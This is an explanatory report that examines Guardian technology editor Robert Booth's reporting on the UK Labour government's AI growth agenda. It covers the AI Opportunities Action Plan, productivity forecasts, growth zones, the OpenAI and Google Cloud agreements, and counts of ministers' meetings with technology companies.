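# Robert Booth's Guardian reporting on the Labour government's AI policy and growth agenda

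## The reporter, the ministers and the growth agenda

Robert Booth is UK technology editor of the Guardian. Since late 2024 he has reported on the Labour government's attempt to use artificial intelligence (AI) to grow the British economy and cut the cost of public services. Labour took office under Keir Starmer in July 2024. Six months later it adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme of 50 recommendations. It then signed agreements with US technology companies and sought investment in data centres. Critics have objected to the access those companies have to government, and to the delay of a law Labour had promised on the most capable AI models.

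Before covering technology, Booth was the Guardian's social affairs correspondent and wrote about care workers, poverty and the Grenfell Tower fire, according to *Robert Booth*, a profile by the public relations agency Bridgehead Communications. The profile lists his recent subjects as AI, public surveillance and technology in public services. The Orwell Foundation, which awards prizes for political writing, describes him as an award-winning journalist who has covered housing and homelessness for over two decades.

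This account relies on pages that cite, quote or respond to Booth's articles, or that report the same events, rather than on the articles themselves. His headlines, bylines and dates come from search listings, and the account describes a story's content only where an independent writer has discussed it.

### Which stories are his

Six stories under Booth's name bear on the growth agenda. With dates where these are known, they are:

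- "UK government failing to list use of AI on mandatory register" (28 November 2024)
- "'Mainlined into UK's veins': Labour announces huge public rollout of AI" (12 January 2025)
- "OpenAI signs deal with UK to find government uses for its models" (21 July 2025)
- "Tech companies' access to UK ministers dwarfs that of child safety groups" (17 January 2026, with Michael Goodier)
- "Treasury calls in Blair thinktank to advise on using AI across public services"
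- "Whitehall's ambition to cut costs using AI is fraught with risk"

These six stories are a small part of his output. Bridgehead's scan found twelve articles by him on health and social care alone between September 2025 and July 2026. Still, judging by the headlines, five of the six are about the state's use of AI, and the story with Goodier is about who gets to see ministers. None is about whether private firms have become more productive, which is where most of the promised growth would have to come from.

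Other writers have cited these stories with varying care. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, names Booth and reports that his OpenAI story carried criticism from civil society groups and "government ministers". She names no minister, so it is unclear whether she meant ministers or members of parliament outside the government. Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, quotes what Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Guardian about the AI register in *How is AI being used in UK government?*. Whittaker gives neither Booth's name nor the headline, and dates the article to November 2042. The subject and month fit Booth's story of November 2024, so this report treats them as the same article.

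Dunton (2026) independently covered the Treasury story in *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*, reporting on 26 February that the Treasury had set up a panel of outside experts to help departments adopt AI. The panel includes the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, as well as IBM and the London firm Faculty AI. Neither company appears in Booth's headline, so the headline alone gives the impression of a narrower panel.

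Not all of the Guardian's reporting on this subject is Booth's. Kiran Stacey and Dan Milmo wrote the May 2025 count of Kyle's meetings with technology companies, which is easy to confuse with the count for ministers across government that Booth and Goodier published eight months later. *A lobbying imbalance* (Black, 2026), a blog post published the day after Booth and Goodier's story, notes that they used records for the two years to October 2025. Kirkwood also cites a Guardian report on a July 2025 agreement with Google Cloud, but she names no author, and there is no good reason to attribute it to Booth. *Revealed*, by the newsletter Democracy for Sale, gives another count, which covers Labour's first six months and uses figures the newsletter obtained itself.

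### Why a government short of growth turned to AI

An economy can grow because people work more hours, or because they produce more in each hour. Economists usually call output per hour productivity, and in Britain it has risen only slowly since the 2008 financial crisis. Labour came to power promising growth, but with little room to pay for better services through higher taxes or more borrowing. AI was appealing because it seemed to offer more output from the same hours of work, in both offices and hospitals.

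Kyle, the secretary of state at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), acted on it within three weeks of taking office. On 26 July 2024 he appointed Matt Clifford to write an AI action plan. Clifford was a technology entrepreneur who also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. DSIT's press release *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits* (2024) gives one figure to support the economic case, an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could ultimately raise British productivity by up to 1.5 per cent a year.

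If productivity rose by an extra 1.5 per cent every year for a decade, an hour's work would yield about 16 per cent more at the end than it would have otherwise. But 1.5 per cent is the top of the range, and DSIT added that the effect depends on how widely firms develop and adopt AI, and that it could come gradually. Clifford's plan was supposed to bring about wide adoption, so the estimate is a reason to want such a plan but not evidence that it would work.

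Rachel Reeves, then chancellor of the exchequer (the finance minister), gave a further reason in the same announcement, saying that AI would help to deliver good public services "whilst saving taxpayers money". Savings do not always produce growth. A tax office that uses AI to answer the same number of letters with fewer staff saves money straight away, but the economy produces more only if those staff find useful work elsewhere or the office uses the freed time to do more. Much of the later argument over Labour's AI policy concerns savings in government, which should not be counted as growth unless one of these things also happens.

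Kyle asked Clifford to consider how Britain could build an AI industry able to compete abroad, and how firms and public bodies could adopt AI faster. The remit also covered the skilled people and data this would require, and the country's needs up to 2030 for compute (the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI systems). Clifford was due to deliver his recommendations in September 2024. Before receiving them, DSIT set up an AI Opportunities Unit to carry them out. The government published the plan and its response on 13 January 2025.

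The announcement does not mention safety. This proves little, because one would not expect a press release about growth to discuss it, and DSIT already housed the institute that tests advanced AI models for dangers. Still, the emphasis had changed since February 2024, when Kyle, then in opposition, said Labour would legally require AI companies to share their test results with the government.

DSIT had also just taken in the Government Digital Service and the Central Digital and Data Office, the teams responsible for the state's own computing. Kyle therefore had to attract AI companies to Britain, spread their products through government and oversee the testing of their models. One minister can do all three honestly, but the jobs conflict with each other, and most of the coverage reflects that conflict.

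A year on, Narayanan (2025), in *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services*, wrote for the campaign group The Citizens that Labour seemed to be betting entirely on AI for growth. This is an overstatement, as Labour was also counting on planning reform and house-building. She argues more convincingly that the government remained "strikingly evasive" about how the AI programme would work in practice.

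Academic critics see different ways Labour's AI agenda might fail. Critch and Luke (2025), in *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda*, point to shortages of compute and skills, weak energy infrastructure, poor data and the slow spread of new technology between organisations. They blame nearly a decade of "hyperactive incrementalism", a rapid series of small initiatives that left fragmented institutions and too little infrastructure. Shearer and Davies (2026), in *Code Dependency*, are more worried about ownership. They find Labour's language on AI both bullish and deferential, and warn that its approach could strengthen the technology monopolies. More power stations and better data would address much of Critch and Luke's criticism, but not Shearer and Davies's concern that Britain could adopt AI quickly and still see much of the benefit go to a few large companies.

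### Who has held the AI brief

Kyle ran DSIT for fourteen months. On 5 September 2025 Starmer made him business and trade secretary and gave DSIT to Liz Kendall. Kanishka Narayan, a Welsh MP first elected in 2024, became her junior minister for AI and online safety that month, according to ForUA's *В уряді Великобританії з'явився міністр з питань ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Bloomberg. Kyle continued to pursue growth in his new post and set a target of nurturing Britain's first trillion-dollar company.

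Andy Burnham then replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, gives the date as 21 July, but the official list of Burnham's first cabinet appointments, the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), is dated 20 July.

Kyle left the cabinet that Monday. *Hove MP leaves cabinet as Burnham becomes Prime Minister* (Brighton and Hove News, 2026) reported him as saying that he was stepping down, but *Peter Kyle sacked, leaving SME late payment law without its champion* (Young, 2026) reported that Burnham had dismissed him, making him the third cabinet minister to go that afternoon. The accounts are compatible, since a minister who knows he is about to be dismissed may announce his own departure. Dismissal seems the better description, since Burnham was removing a number of Starmer's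 allies. Kyle now sits on the back benches as MP for Hove and Portslade.

Kendall left too, and Burnham abolished her department, DSIT. Most of its work passed to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Jonathan Reynolds, while online safety and digital government went elsewhere. The plan had already provoked what Young called a revolt among technology leaders. The argument for the merger is that the ministry responsible for industry and trade now also handles AI policy. But a department with a much larger remit may give AI less attention, and officials could spend a year reorganising.

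Narayan got a bigger job in the reshuffle. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter that Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, sent him on 4 September, gives his post as Minister for Artificial Intelligence in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department. He attends cabinet but, unlike Kyle and Kendall, does not run a department. It is therefore hard to say whether AI has gained or lost standing, because it has a dedicated minister attending cabinet but no longer has a secretary of state whose department was built around technology.

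It is also unclear how new the post is. Koopman (2026) wrote in *'Fantastic news' as Burnham brings Britain's AI minister into Cabinet* that Britain is the first country in Europe with a dedicated AI minister at cabinet level, but ForUA reported that France and Canada had created similar senior posts within the previous two years. The disagreement is probably about what counts as cabinet level.

The change of prime minister has not obviously changed the policy. ForUA noted that Burnham had said little about AI when he took office. Narayan, who had said more, told City AM, the business newspaper Koopman writes for, a week before his promotion that AI was "today's defining currency". He said Britain should back its own companies where it already has unusual strengths, and pointed to a £500m Sovereign AI Fund. Sovereign AI is capacity that a country owns or controls, though people disagree about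 how much control "sovereign" requires. Clifford, who has since taken a job at the US developer Anthropic, called Narayan's promotion "fantastic".

By the autumn Narayan was describing himself as a moderate who wanted a middle course between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026), although the headline suggests he thought pessimism was the more pressing problem in Parliament. Onwurah had pressed him from the other side in her letter, asking among other things whether AI companies' voluntary safety commitments were still enough.

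Booth's stories from 2024 and the first half of 2025 concern the department under Kyle, who was also responsible for the OpenAI agreement. The meeting records that Booth and Goodier analysed end in October 2025, a month after Kendall took over, so they contain no evidence about Burnham's government.

### Three kinds of evidence

This coverage draws on official announcements, public records, and expert or campaign opinion. The sections below discuss each in turn because they support different conclusions.

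Official announcements are good evidence of what ministers and companies promised, when, and in what terms. For example, anyone can check the wording of the OpenAI agreement, a memorandum of understanding that sets out shared aims but is not legally binding. But the people who write announcements want the policy to look successful, and they write before there are any results. A promise of investment shows that a company was willing to be associated with a figure, but finding out whether it spent the money requires later evidence from other sources.

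Public records include the lists that departments publish of their ministers' outside meetings, known as transparency data, and the register on which public bodies are supposed to describe the algorithmic tools they use. These records are harder to spin, and another reporter can repeat the count, though they contain little detail. An entry can show that a minister met a company, but not what either side said or whether the minister changed his mind afterwards. Missing entries are especially hard to interpret, because a department with none on the AI register may have no AI tool to declare, or its officials may not have filled in the form. Kyle conceded to the Guardian, in the remarks Whittaker quotes, that the public sector had not taken transparency about algorithms "seriously enough".

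Opinion is easier to collect than the other two, but harder to weigh. Kirkwood quotes Martha Dark, who runs the campaign group Foxglove, calling the OpenAI agreement more evidence of the government's "credulous approach" to large technology companies. The quotation establishes that Foxglove objects. Whether the government was credulous depends on what officials knew and what they asked for in return, and a campaigner who wasn't part of the talks may not know either. The same caution applies to praise. Clifford, who praised Narayan, had written the plan that Narayan was now to carry forward.

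News stories often combine evidence and reactions to it in the same sentence. In Black's summary of the January 2026 investigation, campaigners for child safety and copyright call the pattern of meetings "shocking" and "disturbing". Government records show the pattern, but the campaigners judging it had far less access than the companies did and every reason to mind. They may be right to be shocked, but a count of meetings cannot settle that because it does not show whether more meetings with campaigners would have changed any decision.

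## Official announcements: growth forecasts, data centres and company agreements

Booth's story about a "huge public rollout of AI" appeared on 12 January 2025, a day before the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, so he was probably using material ministers had released in advance. The image of AI "mainlined" into Britain's veins seems to have come from Starmer. It also appears in the headline of the Institution of Engineering and Technology's report, *Keir Starmer reveals action plan to mainline AI into the veins*. A reporter with a day's notice can pass on a government's figures but has little time to check them, though several can be checked against later documents.

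### What the government agreed to do

Clifford's report, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), has three parts. He wanted the state to build the foundations for AI (compute, data, skills and regulation), spread the technology through public services and private firms, and support British companies working on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The 50 recommendations range in scale from a website of guidance and case studies to a new state unit with the power to invest in AI companies.

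Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for academics and small firms, at least twentyfold by 2030. In footnotes explaining the target, he assumed that each pound spent on chips would buy eight times as much computing by then, so the chips for twenty times the capacity would cost roughly two and a half times as much. He also assumed that AI's need for computing would keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate it grows twentyfold in a little over two years and a thousandfold in five, so public researchers would fall well behind the leading companies even if the government met its target. Clifford more or less conceded this when he wrote that Britain needed to "run to stand still".

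He also wanted AI growth zones, where the government would help data centre developers get planning permission and power. He suggested Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters, as a pilot. A National Data Library would open public datasets to researchers and companies, starting with at least five high-value datasets.

Ministers accepted nearly all of the recommendations in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). They agreed only in part to two, a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI and new immigration routes for graduates of leading AI universities. But agreeing often committed them to little, and the government answered all six recommendations on the data library by saying that DSIT would "explore how it will take forward" the idea. It also promised a compute strategy by spring 2025. Its firmest commitment was to a new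 supercomputing facility that would at least double the capacity of the AI Research Resource.

Alongside the launch, ministers announced that technology firms had committed £14bn and 13,250 jobs, in the UK government press release *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025). The IET names the firms as Vantage Data Centres, Nscale and Kyndryl. The investment comes to more than £1m per job, which is unsurprising because most of the money for data centres goes on buildings and equipment, and few people work in them once they open.

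### From 1.5 per cent to £47bn and £400bn

The productivity estimate that DSIT had quoted when it appointed Clifford reappeared at the launch. It comes from a two-page box in the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2024), where staff modelled two scenarios for the British economy. In one, AI makes workers better at the jobs it complements, and output ends up almost 10 per cent higher. In the other, AI also raises productivity across the economy, and the figure is 16 per cent. Most of the gain comes within a decade.

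The IMF put the annual productivity gain at 0.9 to 1.5 per cent. Over a decade, the lower rate compounds to a little over 9 per cent and the higher to 16 per cent, so the two ends of the range appear to correspond to the two scenarios. If so, ministers who quote "up to 1.5" are using the result that also assumes an economy-wide boost. Even in that scenario, only about a quarter of the additional output comes from using existing labour and equipment more efficiently (total factor productivity). Most of the rest comes from additional investment, which must be funded. The gains are also uneven, with incomes rising by 2 per cent for low-paid workers and almost 14 per cent for the highest paid.

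The UK government valued a 1.5 per cent rise in productivity at up to £47bn a year. A later IMF paper, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), values 2.72 per cent of British output at about £82bn, which makes 1.5 per cent worth about £45bn, close to the government's figure. But this is the value of a single year's improvement. If productivity rose by another 1.5 per cent the next year, the gain would be about twice as large, and after ten years it would be around £480bn a year at today's size of economy. In the IMF's scenario, the £47bn is roughly the amount by which the benefit grows each year, though it is easy to misread as the eventual annual benefit.

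Clifford's own figure is harder to interpret. He wrote that AI adoption could grow the economy "by an additional £400 billion by 2030", and cited a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK. If he meant that output in 2030 would be £400bn higher than otherwise, AI would have to add about 13 per cent to the economy in five or six years. Five years of growth at the IMF's most optimistic rate would add less than 8 per cent, or some £230bn. If he meant the total extra output between 2025 and 2030, the claim is much more modest. For comparison, BCG's *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Methodology* calculates that an extra 0.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year would produce a cumulative £400bn over a decade.

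The government's later estimate supports the modest reading. For the *AI Skills Boost* training programme, officials used three growth rates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from 0.39 to 1.27 per cent a year. These imply total gains of between 4 and 13.5 per cent by 2034. They then reduced each year's gain to reflect how far adoption would have progressed, and arrived at £55bn to £140bn of extra output in 2030. Even the top of this range is only about a third of £400bn. The method is also better than the one behind the £47bn, because it allows for the time firms take to adopt a technology.

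Ministers nevertheless continued to use the IMF's figure. A member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of the effect of business AI on growth. In *Business*, a written answer, the Treasury minister Livermore (2025) began with the IMF's "up to 1.5 percentage points", which depended on Britain embracing AI "fully and safely". He also cited a review in which people from every sector had named AI as a likely source of growth, but neither the review nor the IMF's figure was an official forecast.

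The IMF's staff have since become more cautious. Bellon and colleagues, who include one of the economists behind the 2024 modelling, expect AI to raise British output by about 3 per cent after five years and 8 per cent after ten, half the 16 per cent implied by ministers' favourite scenario. They estimate that clearer regulation and more people with AI skills could add over 3 percentage points to the ten-year figure, still well short of 16 per cent. They also assume that Britain will have dealt with its planning delays, high energy costs and shortage of finance for growing firms. However, their forecast may be too low because they assume that AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 27 per cent, an average from experiments published in 2023. Models have improved so much since then that the true saving may now be considerably larger. The studies they review put the ten-year gain in total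 factor productivity anywhere from below 1 per cent to 35 per cent, a range too wide to justify planning a budget around any single number.

### How a growth zone works, and what exists so far

A company that wants to build an AI data centre in Britain needs planning permission, a grid connection, affordable power and customers for its computing. The growth zones are supposed to help with all four. They offer faster planning approval, and under the 2025 Planning and Infrastructure Act developers anywhere can ask to have a data centre treated as a nationally significant project, which means the local council no longer decides whether to approve it.

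Power is the harder problem. Bellon and colleagues report that some sites face waits of up to five years for a grid connection, and that Britain has the highest electricity prices in the G7. In April 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, stopped connecting projects in the order they had applied and began to favour those that were ready to build and that the system needed, which has shortened the queue substantially. Lower prices will take longer, because the new nuclear stations that ministers have approved will not generate power until the 2030s. In the meantime the government offers energy discounts to zones in Scotland and the North East of England. This makes some sense because Scotland often has more wind power than the grid can carry south, and a nearby data centre can use power that would otherwise be wasted.

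The government planned to find a private partner to build a 100-megawatt data centre at Culham, with room to grow to 500 megawatts. The zone depended on an agreement that would also benefit the local area and the Atomic Energy Authority's fusion research. By January 2026 ministers had designated five zones, which the UK government's infographic on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) lists as Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire.

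In the UK government's one-year update on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), ministers described the AI Growth Zones as "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and "creating more than 15,000 jobs". The update lists bringing the zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do, and its infrastructure pages name no data centre that has opened in a zone, so the ministers' wording could easily mislead readers into thinking that companies had already spent the money and hired the people. The infographic more accurately describes the £68bn of investment since January 2025 as "pledged". That total presumably includes the money for the zones, so the two figures should not be added together.

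Even if every pledged data centre opens, the benefit to Britain will be smaller than the sum invested. Some companies would have built here without a zone. Many of the chips will be imported, and some of the owners will be foreign and take their profits home. Data centres also use land and grid capacity that other employers might want. To find the net benefit, officials would have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which adding up company pledges doesn't do.

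The record on public computing is better. The government switched on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025, and it reports that public AI capacity rose tenfold in a year, from 2 to 21 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Its target for 2030 is 420 exaflops. That is 20 times the 2025 level and 210 times the 2024 level, so ministers appear to be measuring the twentyfold expansion from after Isambard-AI opened, which makes the target harder to reach. Most of the expansion remains to be done. The government has set aside £2bn for it and was due to increase the supercomputing capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026.

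By its own count, the government had met 38 of the 50 recommendations after a year. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reports that the prime minister's data science team built the dashboard that shows this. The count gives a website the same weight as a supercomputer, and ministers can meet a recommendation to establish growth zones by designating them. The data library had more than £100m of funding and some published guidelines, but the government said it had only begun to open up the most valuable datasets. Clifford had called for urgent reform of the copyright rules on training AI, but as of mid-2026, according to Bellon and colleagues, the government was still unwilling to change the law until it was confident that reform would work. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the one-year update but wanted the focus to shift to delivery.

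By then Kendall was lowering expectations, saying in remarks quoted by The Stack that Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had planned to run its models on computers in Britain through a project called Stargate UK. Bellon and colleagues, writing with information up to June 2026, report that OpenAI had paused the project and blamed regulation and energy costs. They date its launch to March 2024, which is probably a mistake, since in July 2025 OpenAI was still exploring whether to invest in British data centres. They expect the government's planning reforms to bring benefits gradually, and only if local planning authorities have enough staff to carry them out.

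### The OpenAI and Google Cloud agreements

This exploration took place under the memorandum of understanding that the government and OpenAI announced on 21 July 2025. According to Kirkwood, the two sides aim, under the heading of research, to develop "sovereign AI" in the UK. She thinks they mean applications that people in Britain build with OpenAI's help.

The part on public services is the broadest. OpenAI would help to spread AI through government and private firms, in areas including justice, defence and security, and education technology. The government's earlier agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, led to a specific product, a smartphone app for government services. Kirkwood finds the breadth alarming, and argues that algorithms in areas like justice have proved inaccurate and likely to repeat harmful biases. That warning is fair for software that scores defendants, but much less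 so for software that transcribes hearings. Because the agreement refers to justice as a whole, it is unclear which of these uses the government has in mind.

On infrastructure, the memorandum stated only that OpenAI might invest in growth zones or support research and development, so the later pause of Stargate UK did not break any promise made in it.

OpenAI may also expand its work with the AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), including through a new programme for sharing technical information, and it plans to tell the government how its models' capabilities and risks are changing. Kirkwood dismisses this as a way to keep attention on "bogus debates about existential risk" and away from harms such as AI's effect on the climate. Yet the public may well gain more from this part of the agreement than from any other. The institute needs to know a good deal about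 a model to judge it properly, and what it learns is useful against ordinary dangers, such as models helping people carry out cyberattacks, as well as extreme ones. A stronger objection is that the arrangement is voluntary, so OpenAI can share less when sharing is inconvenient, which is likely to be when the information matters most.

Kirkwood takes two criticisms of the deal from Booth's story. The politicians she calls ministers complained that the agreement was not specific enough, and civil society groups complained about a lack of transparency. The memorandum supports the first criticism, since much of it concerns what the parties may do or will explore. The second is harder to assess because it is partly about how the government chose OpenAI, which a memorandum would not normally explain. Kirkwood suspects that Kyle's closeness to OpenAI and Google gave them an advantage. She offers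 no direct evidence, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because there was no open competition.

The agreement with Google Cloud, from earlier the same month, raises this problem more sharply. Google would provide free training, with the aim of reaching 100,000 public workers, and would introduce its services across public institutions. A government source told the Guardian that there had been no public tender "as no money was changing hands", according to Kirkwood. Even if that correctly describes the rules, the agreement is still worth a lot to Google. Officials trained on its products will find them easier to use than a competitor's, and a department that later pays for cloud computing will have to include the cost of retraining them if it chooses another supplier.

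Kyle argued that dealing with large technology companies in this way would let the public sector bargain as one customer and get taxpayers better prices. The argument is sound up to a point, since the whole British state has far more influence over a company of Google's size than a single hospital does. But a large buyer gets a good price by being able to switch suppliers, and every worker trained on one supplier's system makes the threat to switch a little less believable. Clifford had seen this danger with supercomputers, and advised the government to use several hardware makers to avoid being locked in to one. Whether Kyle's approach saves money will depend on the prices in later contracts, which cannot be judged from a free training agreement.

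### What "sovereign" means

Kirkwood thinks it absurd to call AI sovereign when it relies on an American company's technology. Part of the disagreement is over what "sovereign" means. In his report, Clifford reserved the word for compute that the public sector owns or allocates, which he expected to be the smallest part of Britain's supply. He used "domestic" for computers that private companies own and run in Britain. By his definition, most of what companies build in the growth zones will be domestic, including anything an American firm owns. But Bellon and colleagues list the zones among the government's investments in sovereign capacity, and the OpenAI memorandum applies the word more broadly still, to software made with a foreign company's models.

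Clifford would answer Kirkwood that Britain cannot make everything itself and should aim for a stake in what matters. He wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and recommended a unit called UK Sovereign AI to invest in promising companies and offer them compute and data. In return, the state would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies govern their technology. The government has since set up and funded the unit. An agreement under which Britain mainly uses OpenAI's products does little for this aim unless British firms also learn to build things they could later run on another company's models.

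Bellon and colleagues estimate what dependence on foreign AI could cost Britain. In their model, if export controls or a dominant supplier raised the cost of adopting foreign AI by 25 per cent, almost all of the expected gain over five years would disappear, a loss of about £82bn a year in output. British firms would recover roughly half of this if they could turn to a domestic alternative 90 per cent as good. The £2bn or so that the government has committed looks like good value by comparison, but it is doubtful that spending on this scale would produce such an alternative. The economists advise against trying to copy the most advanced foreign models. They would rather the government secured the power, chips, data and skills that British developers would need in an emergency.

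They also caution, in a footnote relevant to the growth forecasts, that when British firms pay foreign companies for AI services, part of the measured gain in output goes abroad. Moving the computers to Britain would keep some of that money in the country but would not give Britain control over them. Stargate UK would have counted as domestic compute in Clifford's terms, but OpenAI could still decide to pause it.

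## Public records: ministers' meetings and government use of AI

The agreements with OpenAI and Google Cloud followed months of contact between ministers and technology companies. Departments list some of that contact in the records of meetings they publish every quarter. Ministers point MPs to these lists when asked about it, as Narayan did in *Internet* (2026), a written answer on AI chatbots.

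### What the meeting records leave out

Each entry for a minister's meeting gives the date, the organisation and a short, usually uninformative description of the purpose. Departments also publish senior officials' meetings. The technology news site UKTN, in *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025), quoted an entry from late 2024 describing officials' meeting with Google as a "chat on AI opportunities and technology in government". DSIT released the entry at the end of March 2025, three to six months after the meeting.

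Finding out what people said at a meeting requires a freedom of information request. In April 2025 DSIT received one for its papers on five meetings Kyle held between July and September 2024, including ones with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. DSIT's *Response* (2025), sent eight weeks later, listed eight documents, some briefings for Kyle and the rest officials' notes of the conversations. The department released only part of the information.

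The law lets departments withhold some material outright, such as information from the security services. In other cases officials must weigh the public interest in release against the harm it might do. DSIT applied this test for national security, foreign relations, unfinished policy and commercial secrets, and decided against release each time. It argued that ministers and companies need a "safe space" to develop their thinking on AI. The argument has some merit, since a company will not describe an unreleased product to a minister if its rivals can read the notes. But by then the meetings were nine to eleven months old, and the AI Opportunities Action Plan had been published almost five months earlier.

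Requests sometimes reveal things that a list would not. Democracy for Sale obtained notes of a 25-minute meeting on 24 July 2024, two days before DSIT announced that Clifford would write the plan. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed to act as a "sense check" on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. Officials had blacked out large parts of many documents the newsletter received.

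Political advisers do not have to declare their meetings with companies. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* summarises a Guardian investigation of Chandra, Starmer's chief business adviser, who held 16 meetings with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta in the year to October 2025. Some of the companies raised data centres and growth zones with him, and he offered to help Oracle's UK head meet the prime minister. It took the Guardian 12 months of requests to confirm the meetings. When it asked for all of Chandra's outside meetings, the Cabinet Office refused and called the request "vexatious". Downing Street said meeting businesses was a core part of his job, but it is also a core part of ministers' jobs, and they have to declare their meetings.

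Spotlight on Corruption's *Business groups providing hospitality get most government meetings, new analysis reveals* found that advisers received 68 per cent of events-related hospitality in the five and a half years before the 2024 election. Lists of ministers' meetings may omit phone calls and conversations at receptions, and they don't cover anything that happened before a minister took office. In September 2024, Kyle reminded Amazon executives how much he had dealt with them in opposition, when he had visited Seattle, the company's home city.

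### Counting the meetings

In May 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle had met technology companies 70 per cent more often than his predecessor, Michelle Donelan. He replied in July, in *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London* (2025), "to this crime, I plead guilty". He said he had held 28 meetings in six months, or "around twice a week", but that is about one a week. The error was probably a slip, since it made him sound closer to the industry than he was.

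If the Guardian compared periods of equal length, Donelan had about 16 meetings and Kyle had roughly one more per fortnight than she did. Some increase was to be expected, because DSIT had just taken over the government's digital teams and had more to buy.

Other counts of meetings differ in scope. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) covers Kyle's meetings with seven US companies in the first quarter of 2025, while Democracy for Sale included other ministers and senior officials. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a policy paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, cites Booth and Goodier's investigation for the finding that representatives of companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft met ministers "more than once per working day".

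| Count | Government side | Industry side | Period | Meetings | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, as repeated by Kyle | Kyle | Technology companies | Six months | 28 | 1.1 |
| Tech.eu | Kyle | Seven US companies | January to March 2025 | 15 | 1.2 |
| Democracy for Sale | Ministers and senior officials | Five US companies and two lobby groups | July to December 2024 | 161 | 6.2 |
| Booth and Goodier, as cited by Mackenzie-Gray Scott | Ministers | Technology companies | Two years to October 2025 | Over 500 (implied) | Over 5 |

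City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* gives the 161 meetings alongside Kyle's 28, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Ministers held 114 of the 161 meetings, or 4.4 a week among all of them. Of these, 90 were with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft, and 24 were with the lobby groups techUK and the Startup Coalition. The other 47 meetings involved senior officials. The total may also count some events more than once. In August 2024 Kyle held a roundtable with Google, Amazon Web Services, the Startup Coalition and others, and Democracy for Sale does not explain whether it counted such an event as one meeting or several.

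Tech.eu's figure was up from ten in the previous quarter, but a single trip to San Francisco, where Kyle met OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, could explain most of the increase. Google and Anthropic had four meetings each, together more than half the total. The count understates Kyle's contact with the industry as a whole because it leaves out the smaller North American firms he met that quarter, including AMD, Cohere and CoreWeave.

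Booth and Goodier's implied total is based on there being about 500 working days in two years. Their period starts in late 2023, so the Conservatives were in government for about the first nine months. Siân Berry, a Green MP, overlooks the change of government in her foreword to Mackenzie-Gray Scott's paper, where she contrasts the daily meetings with Labour's failure to keep its promise of AI legislation. An average over both governments cannot show whether Labour ministers met the companies more often than Conservative ministers had.

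Booth and Goodier's headline comparison of technology companies with child safety groups is more useful than the total because both sides were seeking time with the same ministers in the same period. Spotlight on Corruption found a similar imbalance across six departments, with charities and consumer groups getting a small share of the meetings.

### Whether a count can show influence

Kyle's main defence was that meeting technology companies "is the job". He said he also met regulators, company founders, the creative industries and families of victims of social media, and that he was negotiating on behalf of a public sector that spends £21bn a year on technology. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he should not have met the companies at all, but a weaker one to Tim Flagg, head of the British AI trade body UKAI, who complained to City AM that "our voice is not being heard".

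Even a lopsided count of meetings shows only who had access. A minister might meet a company five times and refuse its request, or agree to it after one phone call. Ministers who already believe in AI will also tend to meet AI companies more often, so their enthusiasm could explain both the meetings and the policy.

Notes of what people said are better evidence. According to notes obtained by Democracy for Sale, Amazon executives asked Kyle and Reeves in September 2024 about the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which was investigating the company. Kyle said the regulator was independent but that he "would advocate" for Amazon. Later that month the CMA dropped its inquiry into Amazon's investment in Anthropic, while continuing one into its cloud business. The notes show that Kyle was willing to take the company's side, but not that he spoke to the CMA about the case or influenced its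 decision.

Reeves supplied stronger evidence herself. In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with a former head of Amazon UK. According to Eastern Eye, she later said that businesses, "especially in tech", had complained about the regulator all the time and that this had changed a lot since she "got rid" of him. So she had heard the complaints and was pleased that they had stopped. But companies outside technology had complained too, and the government was anxious for growth and had its own reasons to want a less interventionist regulator.

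### The register of algorithmic tools

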